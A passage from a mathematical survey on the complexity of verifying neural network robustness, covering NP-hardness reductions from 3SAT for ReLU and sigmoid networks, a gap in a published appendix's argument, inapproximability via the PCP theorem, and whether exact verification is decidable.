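t ≤ 0 and y = 0.

Once these bits are fixed, the conditions on the network and the user's constraints are all linear equations or inequalities. Linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether they can all hold at once. The bits that describe the units for any suitable input pass this check, and solving the linear program for any bits that pass gives a suitable input.

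The argument also fills the gap in the original proof. By a standard theorem, a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one of polynomial length. So whenever a suitable input exists, one of polynomial length exists, and the certificate of Katz and colleagues is therefore valid.

For one of the collision avoidance networks, the certificate has 300 bits, and there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways to choose them. If the number of ReLU units is fixed, a verifier can try every choice in polynomial time, however many inputs the network has, so the difficulty comes from the number of units. Reluplex avoids most of the choices by splitting into cases only when it has to, and Katz and colleagues report that the depth of nested splits stayed well below 300. The running time still rose steeply with the radius of the ball. At one of their five test points, proving robustness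 took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for a radius of 0.1.

Sälzer and Lange extend the proof of membership in NP to every piecewise linear activation function, since a certificate can record which of the finitely many linear pieces each unit uses. The logistic function is not made up of finitely many linear pieces, so this proof does not cover sigmoid networks.

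### One hidden layer is enough

The corrected reduction produces a network with several outputs, one for each variable and one for the clauses. Robustness against one rival has only the single function f. Sälzer and Lange close most of this distance by merging everything into one output and one hidden layer. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network computes

N(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ(x)),

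where sⱼ(x) is the sum of the three entries of clause j. Two ReLU units produce each absolute value, so the hidden layer has 2n + m units. On the box where every input lies between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only at the corners. At a corner, the second sum counts the false clauses. N therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For the formula above, with four variables, N is 2 at the satisfying assignment (0, 1, 0, 1), 1 when all inputs are 0, and 0 when all inputs are ½.

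Sälzer and Lange ask whether the output can equal n/2. To turn this into a robustness question, one also needs to know how close to n/2 an unsatisfiable formula can get. Assume that each clause contains three different variables. Moving the inputs away from the nearest corner by distances dᵢ lowers the first sum by Σdᵢ, and it reduces the penalty for any one false clause by at most the same amount. Since an unsatisfiable formula has a false clause at every corner, N never exceeds n/2 − 1. The violation function

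f(x) = N(x) − n/2 + ½

is then positive somewhere in the box if the formula is satisfiable and at most −½ everywhere if it is not. The box is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around (½, …, ½), where f is negative for two or more variables. Finding a violation is therefore NP-hard for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

A later paper, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), covers other input regions. It shows that certifying an upper bound on the output of such a network is coNP-hard for every value of the bound and every input region that contains an open set, including round balls. It credits the extended Reluplex paper with proving hardness for one hidden layer when there are more outputs than inputs, and Weng and colleagues (2018) with proving it for one output when the network may have many layers.

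Sälzer and Lange show that the general problem stays NP-hard even when all weights and biases are limited to zero, any one positive number and any one negative number. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves NP-hardness for networks with only one input and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole assignment as the digits of one base-4 number, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131, which is 29/64. The network outputs a number whose base-4 digits record which clauses fail, so an output of 0 means that the formula is satisfied. Such single-input constructions need depth, because with one hidden layer of ReLU units, f is a chain of straight pieces with at most one kink per unit, and a verifier can evaluate f at every kink and at both ends of the input interval.

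*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* also proves that the general problem remains NP-hard even if each ReLU unit reads only one input, a variant directly relevant to the sigmoid case. In this proof, the units only force each input to 0 or 1. The clauses are output constraints, each requiring a sum of three entries to be at least 1. With a single violation function f instead, such a network would be easy to verify, because f would be a sum of one-variable functions over a box. The hardness depends on the output constraints, which link the variables. A hardness proof that relies on many linear constraints may therefore prove nothing about robustness, which involves only a box and one function.

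### The argument for sigmoid networks

Dvijotham and colleagues wanted a verifier for networks with any activation function. Their method computes upper bounds on the violation, and they justify settling for bounds by stating that the exact problem is NP-hard. For a proof, they refer to an appendix headed "NP-hardness of a verification of a single hidden layer network". It considers one layer of sigmoid units and an ℓ∞ ball, and writes verification as

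maximize Σᵢ cᵢ σ(zᵢ) subject to z = Wx + b and ‖x − x̄‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here zᵢ is the weighted sum that enters hidden unit i, W is the matrix of weights into the hidden layer, and b is that layer's bias vector. The appendix then identifies this as a sigmoidal program, cites Udell and Boyd's proof that sigmoidal programming is NP-hard, and gives no further argument.

The observation is correct. Where cᵢ is positive, cᵢσ(zᵢ) is sigmoidal as it stands. Where cᵢ is negative, the identity −σ(z) = σ(−z) − 1 turns the term into

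|cᵢ| σ(−zᵢ) − |cᵢ|.

One can therefore replace zᵢ with −zᵢ, by reversing the signs of row i of W and of the bias bᵢ, and move the constant out of the maximization. This makes all the coefficients positive. The inputs x can stay in the program as variables that contribute nothing to the objective, and the constraints on x and z are linear. The problem is then to maximize a sum of sigmoidal functions, each of one variable, over a convex set.

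The one-input network from the first section shows what this looks like. Its violation function was σ(6x − 3) + 1.05·σ(−6x − 3) − 0.98 for x between −1 and 1. With z₁ = 6x − 3 and z₂ = −6x − 3, it becomes

maximize σ(z₁) + 1.05·σ(z₂) subject to z₁ + z₂ = −6 and −9 ≤ z₁ ≤ 3,

minus the constant 0.98. The feasible points form a line segment in the plane, from (−9, 3) to (3, −9). In general, the feasible set of z is what remains of the box after the linear map W has stretched, rotated or flattened it and b has shifted it. Each input contributes a line segment in the direction of its column of W, and the feasible set is the sum of these segments, a shape that geometers call a zonotope.

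### The missing step

The appendix proves that every verification problem of this kind is a sigmoidal program, and earlier work proves that some sigmoidal programs are hard. These two facts don't show that any of the verification problems are hard. Linear programs with bounded feasible sets are also sigmoidal programs, because linear functions count as sigmoidal, so the same argument would imply that linear programming is NP-hard, but linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

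Some sigmoid networks are easy in the same way. If no weight in W and no coefficient cᵢ is negative, raising an input never lowers f, so the maximum is at the corner of the box where every input is as large as possible. The verification problem for such a network has exactly the form in the appendix, and its worst input is known in advance.

The phrase "reduces to" may have helped to hide the problem. The appendix uses it for the step from verification to the maximization above, in the ordinary mathematical sense in which an equation reduces to a simpler one. In complexity theory, proving that verification is NP-hard requires a reduction in the opposite direction, from a known NP-hard problem to the verification of networks.

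Udell and Boyd's proof doesn't provide such a translation, because the programs it constructs have different objectives and constraints from verification problems. Their objectives consist of the quadratic terms xᵢ(xᵢ − 1), whereas a network has logistic terms. They also require x to satisfy an arbitrary system of equations Ax = b, whereas verification allows x to be any point in a box.

The difference in the objective is fairly easy to overcome. The proof needs a function that has the same value at 0 and at 1 and is lower in between, and two logistic terms can provide one:

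g(x) = σ(6x − 6) + σ(−6x).

This function is about 0.502 at 0 and 1 and about 0.095 halfway between them. It is convex on this interval because both arguments stay at or below 0, where the logistic function is convex. If each xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) is replaced with g(xᵢ) and the equations are kept, the maximum is n·g(0) exactly when Ax = b has a solution in zeros and ones. The number g(0) is irrational, but when no such solution exists, the maximum is far enough below n·g(0) that a rational threshold of polynomial length fits between them. Maximizing sums of logistic terms under arbitrary linear equations is therefore NP-hard.

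The obstacle is the equations Ax = b, which rule out inputs, often all of them. Without these equations, the new program is trivial, since every corner of the box attains the maximum. A network's equations z = Wx + b only define z, so every x in the box satisfies them for some z and no input is ruled out.

The feasible sets also have different shapes. Reflecting an input through the reference point x̄ gives another input in the box, so the feasible set of z is always symmetric about its centre, and it is never empty. The sets in Udell and Boyd's proof need not be symmetric. The equation 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃ = 5, the earlier example with a solution in zeros and ones, cuts the unit cube in a pentagon. A pentagon has no centre of symmetry, so it is not the image of any box under a linear map. Therefore, no choice of W and b makes the network's feasible set match the one in the proof.

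A network might instead imitate the equations through its objective, by lowering f wherever Ax = b fails. Udell and Boyd's draft cites Cybenko's 1989 proof that sums of S-shaped functions of linear combinations can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, including the sum of the terms xᵢ(xᵢ − 1) minus a heavy penalty for breaking the equations. But the theorem doesn't limit the number of units or the size of the weights, while a reduction has to write down the whole network in polynomial time. The approximation error must also be smaller than the difference between yes and no instances, which can be less than 10⁻²⁹ in Udell and Boyd's proof. A direct reduction to networks of logistic units therefore has to control both the size of the network and the error. Such reductions exist, so the conclusion of the 2018 appendix is true even though its argument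 doesn't establish it.

The error has little effect on the rest of the 2018 paper. In the main text, Dvijotham and colleagues state that the maximization is NP-hard "in general", for a formulation that allows any activation function. This includes ReLU networks, for which the reductions from 3SAT prove hardness. The appendix matters where they discuss sigmoid and tanh networks in particular. In their image experiments, for example, they say that computing the exact share of test images with an adversarial example would require solving an NP-hard problem for each image. Their bounds are valid in any case, because computing them doesn't rely on the exact problem being hard.

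### What the observation does establish

The appendix implies that any method that solves sigmoidal programs can verify a sigmoid network with one hidden layer. One such method is Udell and Boyd's branch and bound, which needs a range for each zᵢ before it can start. That range is easy to compute over a box, since every input can take its most favourable value at once.

In the one-input example, both z₁ and z₂ range from −9 to 3. Replacing both logistic curves with their envelopes and keeping the equation z₁ + z₂ = −6 gives an upper bound of about 1.011 on σ(z₁) + 1.05·σ(z₂). If the constant score of label A is 1.1, the violation is at most −0.089, so solving a single concave problem proves the network robust. For the same network, the crude bound on the violation in the first section, which allowed both units to be on at once, was 0.853, too weak to prove robustness.

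A violation exists when the score is 0.98. The bound is then 0.031, and the concave problem has its optimum at x ≈ −0.90. The true value of f there is about −0.018, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a violation, and it splits the range at that point. On the left-hand piece, the concave problem has its optimum at x = −1, where f is about 0.020, so the verifier has found the adversarial example that the uphill search from x = 0.5 missed.

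The observation also holds for a round ball, since the constraint set of a sigmoidal program can be any closed, bounded convex set. It doesn't extend directly to deeper networks. The inputs to a second hidden layer are weighted sums of the values σ(zᵢ) from the first, and the constraints that express this are nonlinear equations. The feasible set is then generally not convex, so the problem in this form is no longer a sigmoidal program.

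Verifying networks with one sigmoid layer is a special case of sigmoidal programming, so hardness can carry over from verification to sigmoidal programming, but not automatically in the other direction. If verifying these networks is NP-hard, then sigmoidal programming is NP-hard even when every function is logistic and the constraints only describe a box and its linear image.

### Later references to the claim

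Later work on complexity seems to repeat the 2018 argument rarely, if at all. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) cite NP-completeness for networks with piecewise linear activations. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, they cite a different result, on verification with tolerance. They write that most earlier work had left many questions about the complexity of such networks open.

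## Direct proofs of hardness for networks of logistic units

To supply the step missing from the 2018 argument, one has to start from a problem known to be hard and build a sigmoid network out of it. 3SAT works, as it did for ReLU networks, and one hidden layer is enough. The construction uses steep units. If k is large, σ(kt) is close to 0 for negative t and close to 1 for positive t, and the error shrinks exponentially with the distance from the switching point t = 0:

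1 − σ(kt) = σ(−kt) < exp(−kt).

A steep logistic unit is therefore almost a threshold gate, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum is large enough and 0 otherwise. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) uses this substitution to turn any circuit of s threshold gates with whole-number weights up to W into a logistic network of the same size and depth, with weights larger only by a factor of log²(sW). But that result covers only inputs of 0 or 1, and a verifier has to consider every point of a box. The network for 3SAT therefore needs extra units that make the points in between useless to an attacker.

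### The network

Take a formula with n variables and m clauses, each clause containing three different variables, and let N = n + m. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each variable also gets two hidden units, which together contribute

V(xᵢ) = σ(k(xᵢ − 0.95)) + σ(k(0.05 − xᵢ)).

One unit switches on just before the right end of the interval and the other just before the left end, so V is close to 1 at both ends and close to 0 in the middle. V never reaches 1, because two logistic values sum to 1 only when their arguments sum to 0, and here the arguments sum to −0.9k.

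Each clause gets one hidden unit. The value of a literal (a variable or its negation) is xᵢ if the variable appears plain and 1 − xᵢ if it appears negated. If s is the sum of the clause's three literal values, its unit computes

σ(k(s − 0.65)).

At a corner of the box, s is the number of true literals in the clause, so it is at least 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it is not. The proof has to allow each false literal a value of up to 0.1, so s is at most 0.3 for a false clause. The switching point is therefore 0.65, halfway between 0.3 and 1, rather than 0.5.

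The output adds up all 2n + m hidden units:

F(x) = V(x₁) + … + V(xₙ) + Σⱼ σ(k(sⱼ − 0.65)).

If each V counts as one term, this sum has N terms, each below 1. F can therefore come close to N only if every input is near 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied.

### The two bounds

Let k be at least 20·ln(4N). Then exp(−0.05k) is at most 1/(4N), so the output of any unit whose unscaled argument is at least 0.05 from its switching point is within 1/(4N) of 0 or 1.

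Suppose the formula is satisfiable, and feed the network a satisfying assignment. For each variable, one of the two units is 0.05 past its switching point, and each clause unit is at least 0.35 past. All N terms exceed 1 − 1/(4N), and so

F(x) > N − 1/4.

Now suppose the formula is unsatisfiable, and take any input x. If some xᵢ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, both of its units are at least 0.05 short of switching on, so V(xᵢ) is below 1/(2N). The other N − 1 terms are each below 1, so the total is below N − 1 + 1/(2N), which is at most N − 3/4.

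If no xᵢ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. The result is an assignment, and because the formula is unsatisfiable, it makes some clause false. Each literal in that clause had a value below 0.1 before rounding, so s is below 0.3 and the clause unit is at least 0.35 short of its switching point. It contributes less than 1/(4N), the other N − 1 terms are below 1, and again

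F(x) < N − 3/4.

A threshold of N − ½ separates the two cases. Let the rival label have the score F(x) and the original label the constant score N − ½, so the violation function is f = F − N + ½. The reference input is (½, …, ½) and ε is ½ in the ℓ∞ distance, so the ball is the whole box. At the reference input, the variable units add up to less than ½ and the clause units to less than m, so f is negative and the network assigns the original label. The largest value of f over the ball is above ¼ if the formula is satisfiable and below −¼ if it is not.

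The translation also has to run in polynomial time. The network it produces has 2n + m hidden units, and k can be any whole number above the bound. Fourteen times the number of binary digits of 4N is always large enough for k, and the translation can compute it without evaluating a logarithm. All the weights and biases are then short fractions. Finding a violation is therefore NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer of logistic units, and certifying robustness is coNP-hard.

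### Three variables worked out

With three variables there are eight possible clauses that use all three, one for each pattern of negations. Together they are unsatisfiable, because every assignment makes exactly one of them false. Here N = 11, and 20·ln(44) is about 75.7, so k = 76 will do. The clause (X₁ or not X₂ or X₃), for example, becomes the unit

σ(76x₁ − 76x₂ + 76x₃ + 26.6).

At every corner of the cube, each of the three variables contributes σ(3.8) ≈ 0.978, seven clause units are on, and one is off. F is therefore about 9.93, below the threshold of 10.5. The proof shows that F is at most 10.25 everywhere in the box.

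If the clause (not X₁ or not X₂ or not X₃) is removed, setting all three variables to true satisfies the rest. N falls to 10 and the threshold to 9.5.

| Input | Variable units | F with eight clauses (threshold 10.5) | F with seven clauses (threshold 9.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 2.93 | 9.93 | 9.93 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2.93 | 9.93 | 8.93 |
| (½, 1, 1) | 1.96 | 7.96 | 7.96 |
| (½, ½, 1) | 0.98 | 8.98 | 7.98 |
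| (½, ½, ½) | 0.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 |

The score at (1, 1, 1) is the same in both networks because the removed clause was the one this corner did not satisfy. Removing the clause changes the answer because it lowers the threshold by 1 without lowering this score.

The last two rows show why the variable units are necessary. At (½, ½, ½) every clause has s = 1.5, so all eight clause units are on even though no assignment satisfies all eight clauses. Without the variable units, every formula would produce a violation. The same fault invalidated the first published reduction for ReLU networks.

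With seven clauses, the adversarial examples are hard to find by searching because all three inputs must exceed 0.952, which leaves less than 0.011 per cent of the box. A gradient attack that starts at the reference input has no direction to follow either. The clause units are saturated there and the contributions of the variable units cancel, so the gradient is zero in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, as it was for most images in Brendel and Bethge's saturated network.

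### What the reduction covers

The reduction proves the result that the 2018 appendix was meant to prove, for the same kind of network, with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and an ℓ∞ ball. It also answers a question that Udell and Boyd's proof left open. Since F is a sum of logistic functions of linear combinations, sigmoidal programming is NP-hard even when every function is logistic and the constraints describe only a box and its linear image. No system of equations Ax = b is needed. The output weights are all 1, so the difficulty comes from inputs that increase some hidden units and decrease others, not from terms of opposite sign in the output.

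The weights stay small because they grow only logarithmically with the formula's length. When N is one million, k = 305 is enough.

Neither half of the argument for unsatisfiable formulas required the inputs to lie between 0 and 1. An input of 7 counts as true and an input of −3 as false, and a literal that is false after rounding still has a value below 0.1. The upper bound N − 3/4 therefore holds for all real inputs. The ReLU network that Wurm builds from a formula has the same property.

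As a result, the set of permitted inputs does not have to be a cube. It only has to contain the corners of one. For a reference input x̄ and a radius ε, place a small cube of half-width h around x̄ and feed the network

xᵢ = ½ + (uᵢ − x̄ᵢ)/(2h),

where u is the actual input. For the ℓ∞ distance, h = ε. For the Euclidean distance, h = ε/n puts every corner inside the ball. Finding a violation is then NP-hard for round balls too, and for balls of any given radius, as *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* shows for ReLU units. The price is larger weights, since the rescaling multiplies every input weight by 1/(2h). With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, the factor is 50.

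The maximum of F differs by more than ½ between the satisfiable and unsatisfiable cases, whereas the gap could be vanishingly small in the proof for general sigmoidal programs. An algorithm that computed this maximum to within ¼ would decide whether the formula is satisfiable, so verification with tolerance is also NP-hard, for example with δ = 0.1.

An error of ¼ is very small compared with a maximum near one million, so the reduction so far does not rule out a fast algorithm that always gets within 1 per cent of the maximum, or even within a thousandth of 1 per cent.

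### A gap that grows with the network

To exclude such algorithms, one needs formulas that are either satisfiable or far from it. The PCP theorem, a result of the early 1990s about proofs that a randomized checker can verify by reading only a few bits, provides them. Trevisan's survey *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2004) uses it to show that, for some constants B and α, 3SAT translates in polynomial time into formulas in which no variable occurs in more than B clauses. Satisfiable formulas stay satisfiable, while an unsatisfiable formula becomes one in which every assignment fails at least a fraction α of the clauses.

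The limit on occurrences comes from a reduction that Haviv, Regev and Ta-Shma (2007), in *On the Hardness of Satisfiability with Bounded Occurrences in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy*, credit to Papadimitriou and Yannakakis in 1991. It replaces each variable with a separate copy for every clause in which the variable occurs, and adds two-literal clauses that require certain pairs of copies to agree. These pairs are the edges of an expander, a graph with few edges per vertex in which every set of at most half the vertices has at least as many edges leaving it as it has vertices. If t copies of a variable disagree with the majority, at least t of the added clauses fail. Changing those copies to the majority value makes at most t of the original clauses fail, so letting copies disagree never increases the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied.

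The network needs one change. In the first reduction, a satisfiable formula had to satisfy every clause and a single lost term was decisive. Now an unsatisfiable formula fails many clauses, and an input in the middle of its range could switch on several of their units at the cost of one V. Multiplying V by B in the output removes the advantage:

F(x) = B·(V(x₁) + … + V(xₙ)) + Σⱼ σ(k(sⱼ − 0.65)).

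Let T = Bn + m be the value F would have if every term were perfect, and let η = exp(−0.05k) be the error of a unit 0.05 from its switching point. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives F > (1 − η)T.

If it is not, take any input and suppose that r of its coordinates lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Round all the coordinates. At least αm clauses fail. The r middle coordinates occur in at most Br clauses, so at least αm − Br of the failed clauses contain none of them, and the units for those clauses are off. The clause units therefore lose at least αm − Br, while the variable units of the r middle coordinates lose Br, in both cases up to small errors. The Br cancels, and what remains is

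F(x) < T − αm + 2ηT.

Each variable occurs in at least one clause, so n is at most 3m and T is at most (3B + 1)m. The loss αm is therefore at least a constant fraction α/(3B + 1) of T. If k is chosen so that η is a sixth of this fraction, the errors take up at most half of the gap. It is therefore NP-hard to approximate the maximum of F to within some constant percentage.

The same calculation also implies that k is a constant, since η only has to be smaller than a constant. The weights and hidden biases all come from one finite list that does not depend on the formula, so they don't need to grow even logarithmically. Only the number of units and the final threshold grow.

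The constant is small, though. Trevisan notes that an expander with 14 edges per vertex suffices, which gives B = 29. A formula with m₀ clauses then becomes one with 3m₀ variables and 43m₀ clauses, and T is 130m₀. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment fails almost an eighth of the clauses. The loss is then about m₀/8, or T/1,040. With k = 175, the maximum for satisfiable formulas exceeds the maximum for the others by about 0.05 per cent of T. Unless P equals NP, this rules out fast algorithms with an error of 0.02 per cent, but not those with an error of 1 per cent. A smaller construction might rule out larger errors.

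Weighting V by the number of occurrences also shows that verification is hard even when each clause unit reads only two inputs, rather than up to three as in the networks above. Verification is easy if every hidden unit reads only one input. The proof is another reduction from MAXCUT. For each edge from u to v, write the two clauses (u or v) and (not u or not v). Both hold if u and v are in different groups, and exactly one holds if they are in the same group, so maximizing the number of satisfied clauses maximizes the cut. The number of cut edges is a whole number, so with k again proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, the maximum of F determines the size of the largest cut.

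### The published result for squashable activations

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, proved hardness for logistic units as part of a more general theorem. The paper appeared in 2022 at POPL, a conference on programming languages. Its theorem covers every activation function that the paper calls squashable. A function is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at two different values, one far to the left and one far to the right. It is also squashable if one can build such a function by scaling, adding and nesting copies of it. The logistic function levels off at 0 and 1. ReLU does not level off on the right, but

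ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x))

is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, and stays there. Softplus, ln(1 + exp(x)), works in the same way. Multiplying the input of any function that levels off in this way by a large enough number gives an approximate step.

Wang and colleagues study range approximation, the problem of estimating, to within δ, the smallest and largest values of a network that maps the box [0, 1]ⁿ into the interval from 0 to 1. If δ is at least ½, answering ½ for both is always acceptable. For every smaller δ, whether 0.01 or 0.49, the problem is NP-hard and coNP-hard. It stays hard for δ close to ½ because the network's last activation can turn a small difference in its input into outputs close to 0 or close to 1.

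The reduction from 3SAT nests three layers of adjusted activations. The innermost layer acts on each literal. It maps a literal value of at least 0.7 to an output between 0.5 and 0.6, and a value of at most 0.6 to an output between −0.2 and −0.1. A clause with at least one true literal therefore has a sum of at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. The middle layer turns each clause's sum into a reward between 1/(2m) and 1/m if the sum is at least 0.1, and into a penalty of at least 1 if the sum is at most 0. If all m clauses are true, the rewards add up to at least ½. If any clause is false, the total is negative, because the penalty exceeds the combined rewards of the other clauses. The outermost activation maps a total of ½ or more to an output above ½ + δ, and a total of 0 or less to an output below ½ − δ.

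The innermost layer here makes separate units for the variables unnecessary. An input of ½ gives both a variable and its negation the value ½, and this layer maps both to false. The one-layer network has no layer before the clauses to do this, so it penalizes intermediate inputs in the output sum. The published construction can also drop a layer for robustness verification, because the outermost activation never decreases and a threshold on the sum beneath it gives the same answer. This leaves two hidden layers, one more than the derivation above needs.

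Wang and colleagues state as a corollary that, for networks with any squashable activation, it is NP-hard to decide whether some input and its output satisfy a given list of linear constraints. The constraints in their proof confine each input to between 0 and 1 and require the output to exceed ½, so each instance is a robustness question with one violation function. The NP-hardness for ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 is a special case of the corollary.

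The proof may not cover "any squashable activation". The middle layer has to distinguish rewards of size 1/m from 0, so its activation must come within about 1/m of its upper limit. The definition does not specify how quickly a squashable function approaches its limits. If the approach is extremely slow, the number that multiplies the function's input could have too many digits to write down in polynomial time. Logistic units need a multiplier proportional to ln m, so the proof works for them. For very slow functions, combining the clauses two at a time in a binary tree would require only a fixed accuracy at each step, but it would make the network deeper.

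The paper also gives an upper bound by further assuming that the network runs in polynomial time and that its inputs have finite precision, so there are only exponentially many of them. Under these assumptions, Wang and colleagues place range approximation in a class they call Δ₂, which they define as the problems that can be stated both as "is there a u such that for every v a quickly checkable condition holds" and with the two quantifiers in the opposite order. (Textbooks usually reserve the name for the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle, a class that may be smaller.) A range from a to b means that some input gives the output a, some input gives the output b, and every input gives an output between them. The last condition does not depend on the first two, so the quantifiers can go in either order.

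They call a problem with these upper and lower bounds "Δ₂-intermediate" and conclude that range approximation is strictly harder than any NP-complete problem if coNP is not contained in NP. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because being hard for both NP and coNP adds no computational difficulty beyond 3SAT. An algorithm that estimates the maximum can report either that a formula is satisfiable or that it is not. The hardness proofs don't need either of the two assumptions, but the upper bound does. It therefore doesn't apply to exact verification, which satisfies neither assumption because it allows every real input in the ball and the outputs of a sigmoid network are irrational.

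The paper's main subject is interval analysis, which encloses each unit's possible outputs in a range and passes the ranges through the network. Its central theorem is that for every continuous function and every permitted error, some network approximates the function within that error and has interval bounds that are just as accurate on every box. So any task that has a robust solution also has a network that is easy to verify. But constructing the network takes time exponential in the number of inputs, and the hardness result makes a fast general method unlikely. Interval analysis is fast, so if one could also quickly convert any given network into an equivalent one with accurate interval bounds, one could quickly determine whether a 3SAT formula is satisfiable by converting its network and running the analysis.

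Other published results cover logistic units only for verification with tolerance. Bournez and colleagues prove that this version is NP-complete even when no layer has more than six units. Isac and colleagues cite an earlier claim that it is NP-complete for all networks with Lipschitz-continuous activations, whose outputs can change only at a limited rate.

### Why the hardness of training is a separate matter

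Two older theorems concern training a single sigmoid unit rather than verifying a network. Hush (1999), in *Training a Sigmoidal Node Is Hard*, proved that it is NP-hard to find nearly optimal weights when the error is the sum of absolute differences from the targets. Síma (2002), in *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard*, proved that for a logistic unit with squared error, even getting the total error within 1 of the lowest possible value is NP-hard. In training, the examples are fixed and the weights are unknown, while in verification the weights are fixed and the input is unknown. A single unit is easy to verify, even though training it is NP-hard, because σ is increasing and each input's worst value depends only on the sign of its weight. For larger networks, Wurm points out that an unknown input is multiplied only by constant weights, whereas unknown weights in successive layers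 multiply one another, which makes some questions about uncertain weights ∃ℝ-complete (as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers) even in networks with no nonlinear units. The two problems are formally connected when all the targets are 0 or 1. The sum of absolute errors of a single logistic unit is then a constant plus a sum of terms ±σ(w·x), one for each training example x. As a function of w, this is a network with one hidden layer whose input is w and whose hidden-layer weights are the training examples. To derive the hardness of verification from Hush's theorem in this way, one would still have to show that the hard training sets can have such targets and that good weights lie within a ball of known size.

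## Whether exact verification of sigmoid networks is decidable

The NP-hardness proof for logistic networks does not establish whether exact verification is in NP, or even whether it is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always eventually stops with the correct answer. For ReLU networks, the problem is in NP because a certificate can record each unit's linear piece, and it is decidable because an algorithm can try every certificate.

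Logistic units have no linear pieces, so the argument used for ReLU networks doesn't apply to them. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that this argument fails even for ReLU networks when the input ball is round, because the condition on the input is then no longer linear.

### The violating input as a certificate

What remains as a certificate is the violating input. Consider a network with one input and the violation function

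f(x) = σ(x) − σ(2x) − 0.15 on the interval [−2, 2].

With y = exp(−x), the derivative of f is zero when y + 1/y = 1 + √5, and the maximum is at the solution y ≈ 2.890, which is x ≈ −1.061. This y is algebraic, meaning that it is a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that the logarithm of a positive algebraic number other than 1 is never algebraic. The maximizer x = −ln y is therefore transcendental, meaning not algebraic, so it cannot be written as a fraction of integers.

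A certificate does not have to be the maximizer, however. Since f is continuous, any violation has rational violations close to it, and x = −1.05 is one here. But the maximum of f is only about 0.00014. Raising the constant from 0.15 towards 0.1501416, where the violation disappears, shrinks the interval of violating inputs, so a certificate needs more and more digits.

Checking the certificate is a separate difficulty. With one hidden layer and a rational input, f combines numbers such as e and e², with exponents known in advance. A second layer applies the exponential function to the results of the first. A single unit feeding another, at input 1, outputs

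σ(σ(1)) = 1/(1 + exp(−1/(1 + exp(−1)))) ≈ 0.67504.

Computing σ(σ(1)) to five digits is enough to show that it is greater than 0.675. But if two such expressions were exactly equal, computing more digits would never prove it. Lindemann's theorem does not help, because it requires an algebraic exponent and σ(1) is transcendental. Wurm notes that for some activations it may be impossible to determine which of two outputs is larger, even for a single given input.

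Proving that exact verification is in NP this way would require polynomial bounds on both the number of digits in the violating input and the precision of the check. Nobody has found such bounds for deep sigmoid networks.

### Only ties are in doubt

Exact verification is possible for most individual networks. If the maximum of f over the ball is positive, a program can list rational inputs and compute f at each of them with increasing precision until it finds one where f is certainly positive. If the maximum is negative, another program can prove this by branch and bound. Running both programs side by side gives the correct answer for networks of any depth, unless the maximum is exactly 0, in which case neither program stops.

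Such ties exist. For example, the function σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1 is 0 for every x, so a network with this violation function is robust if a tie keeps the label. Anyone who knows the identity can see this immediately, but numerical bounds can never rule out a small positive value. In a deep network, a tie could come from an identity that nobody recognizes.

Decidability therefore depends on whether one can compute, from the weights and the ball, a positive number that the absolute value of the maximum of f must exceed unless the maximum is 0. Such a number would determine when the two programs could stop and declare a tie.

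In *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, Hankala, Hannula and colleagues (2023) study statements that there are real numbers satisfying a list of conditions, which may use the exponential function. They prove that if all the conditions are strict inequalities, a program can list every true statement. This works because a solution remains a solution after any small enough change, so some solutions are rational. The argument fails when equations are allowed, and the upper bound they prove for that case is two levels higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in their definition. It is unknown whether equations make the problem harder, and Hankala and colleagues note that an answer would settle Tarski's exponential function problem.

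### From networks to Tarski's problem

Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every first-order statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order. Such statements may contain "for all" and "there is". He then asked whether this remains true if statements may also use the exponential function, and the question has been open since the 1950s.

*Verisig*, a paper from the University of Pennsylvania on control systems that contain neural networks, connects this problem with verification. A logistic unit with output h satisfies

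h · (1 + exp(−w·x − b)) = 1.

Any verification question becomes a statement of the kind Tarski asked about once we write one such equation for every unit and add the conditions on the inputs and outputs. An algorithm for his problem would therefore verify sigmoid networks of any depth.

Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns numbers z₁, …, zₙ that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients, not all zero, equals 0. According to the conjecture, at least n of the 2n numbers

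z₁, …, zₙ, exp(z₁), …, exp(zₙ)

are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them, apart from trivial ones such as 0 = 0.

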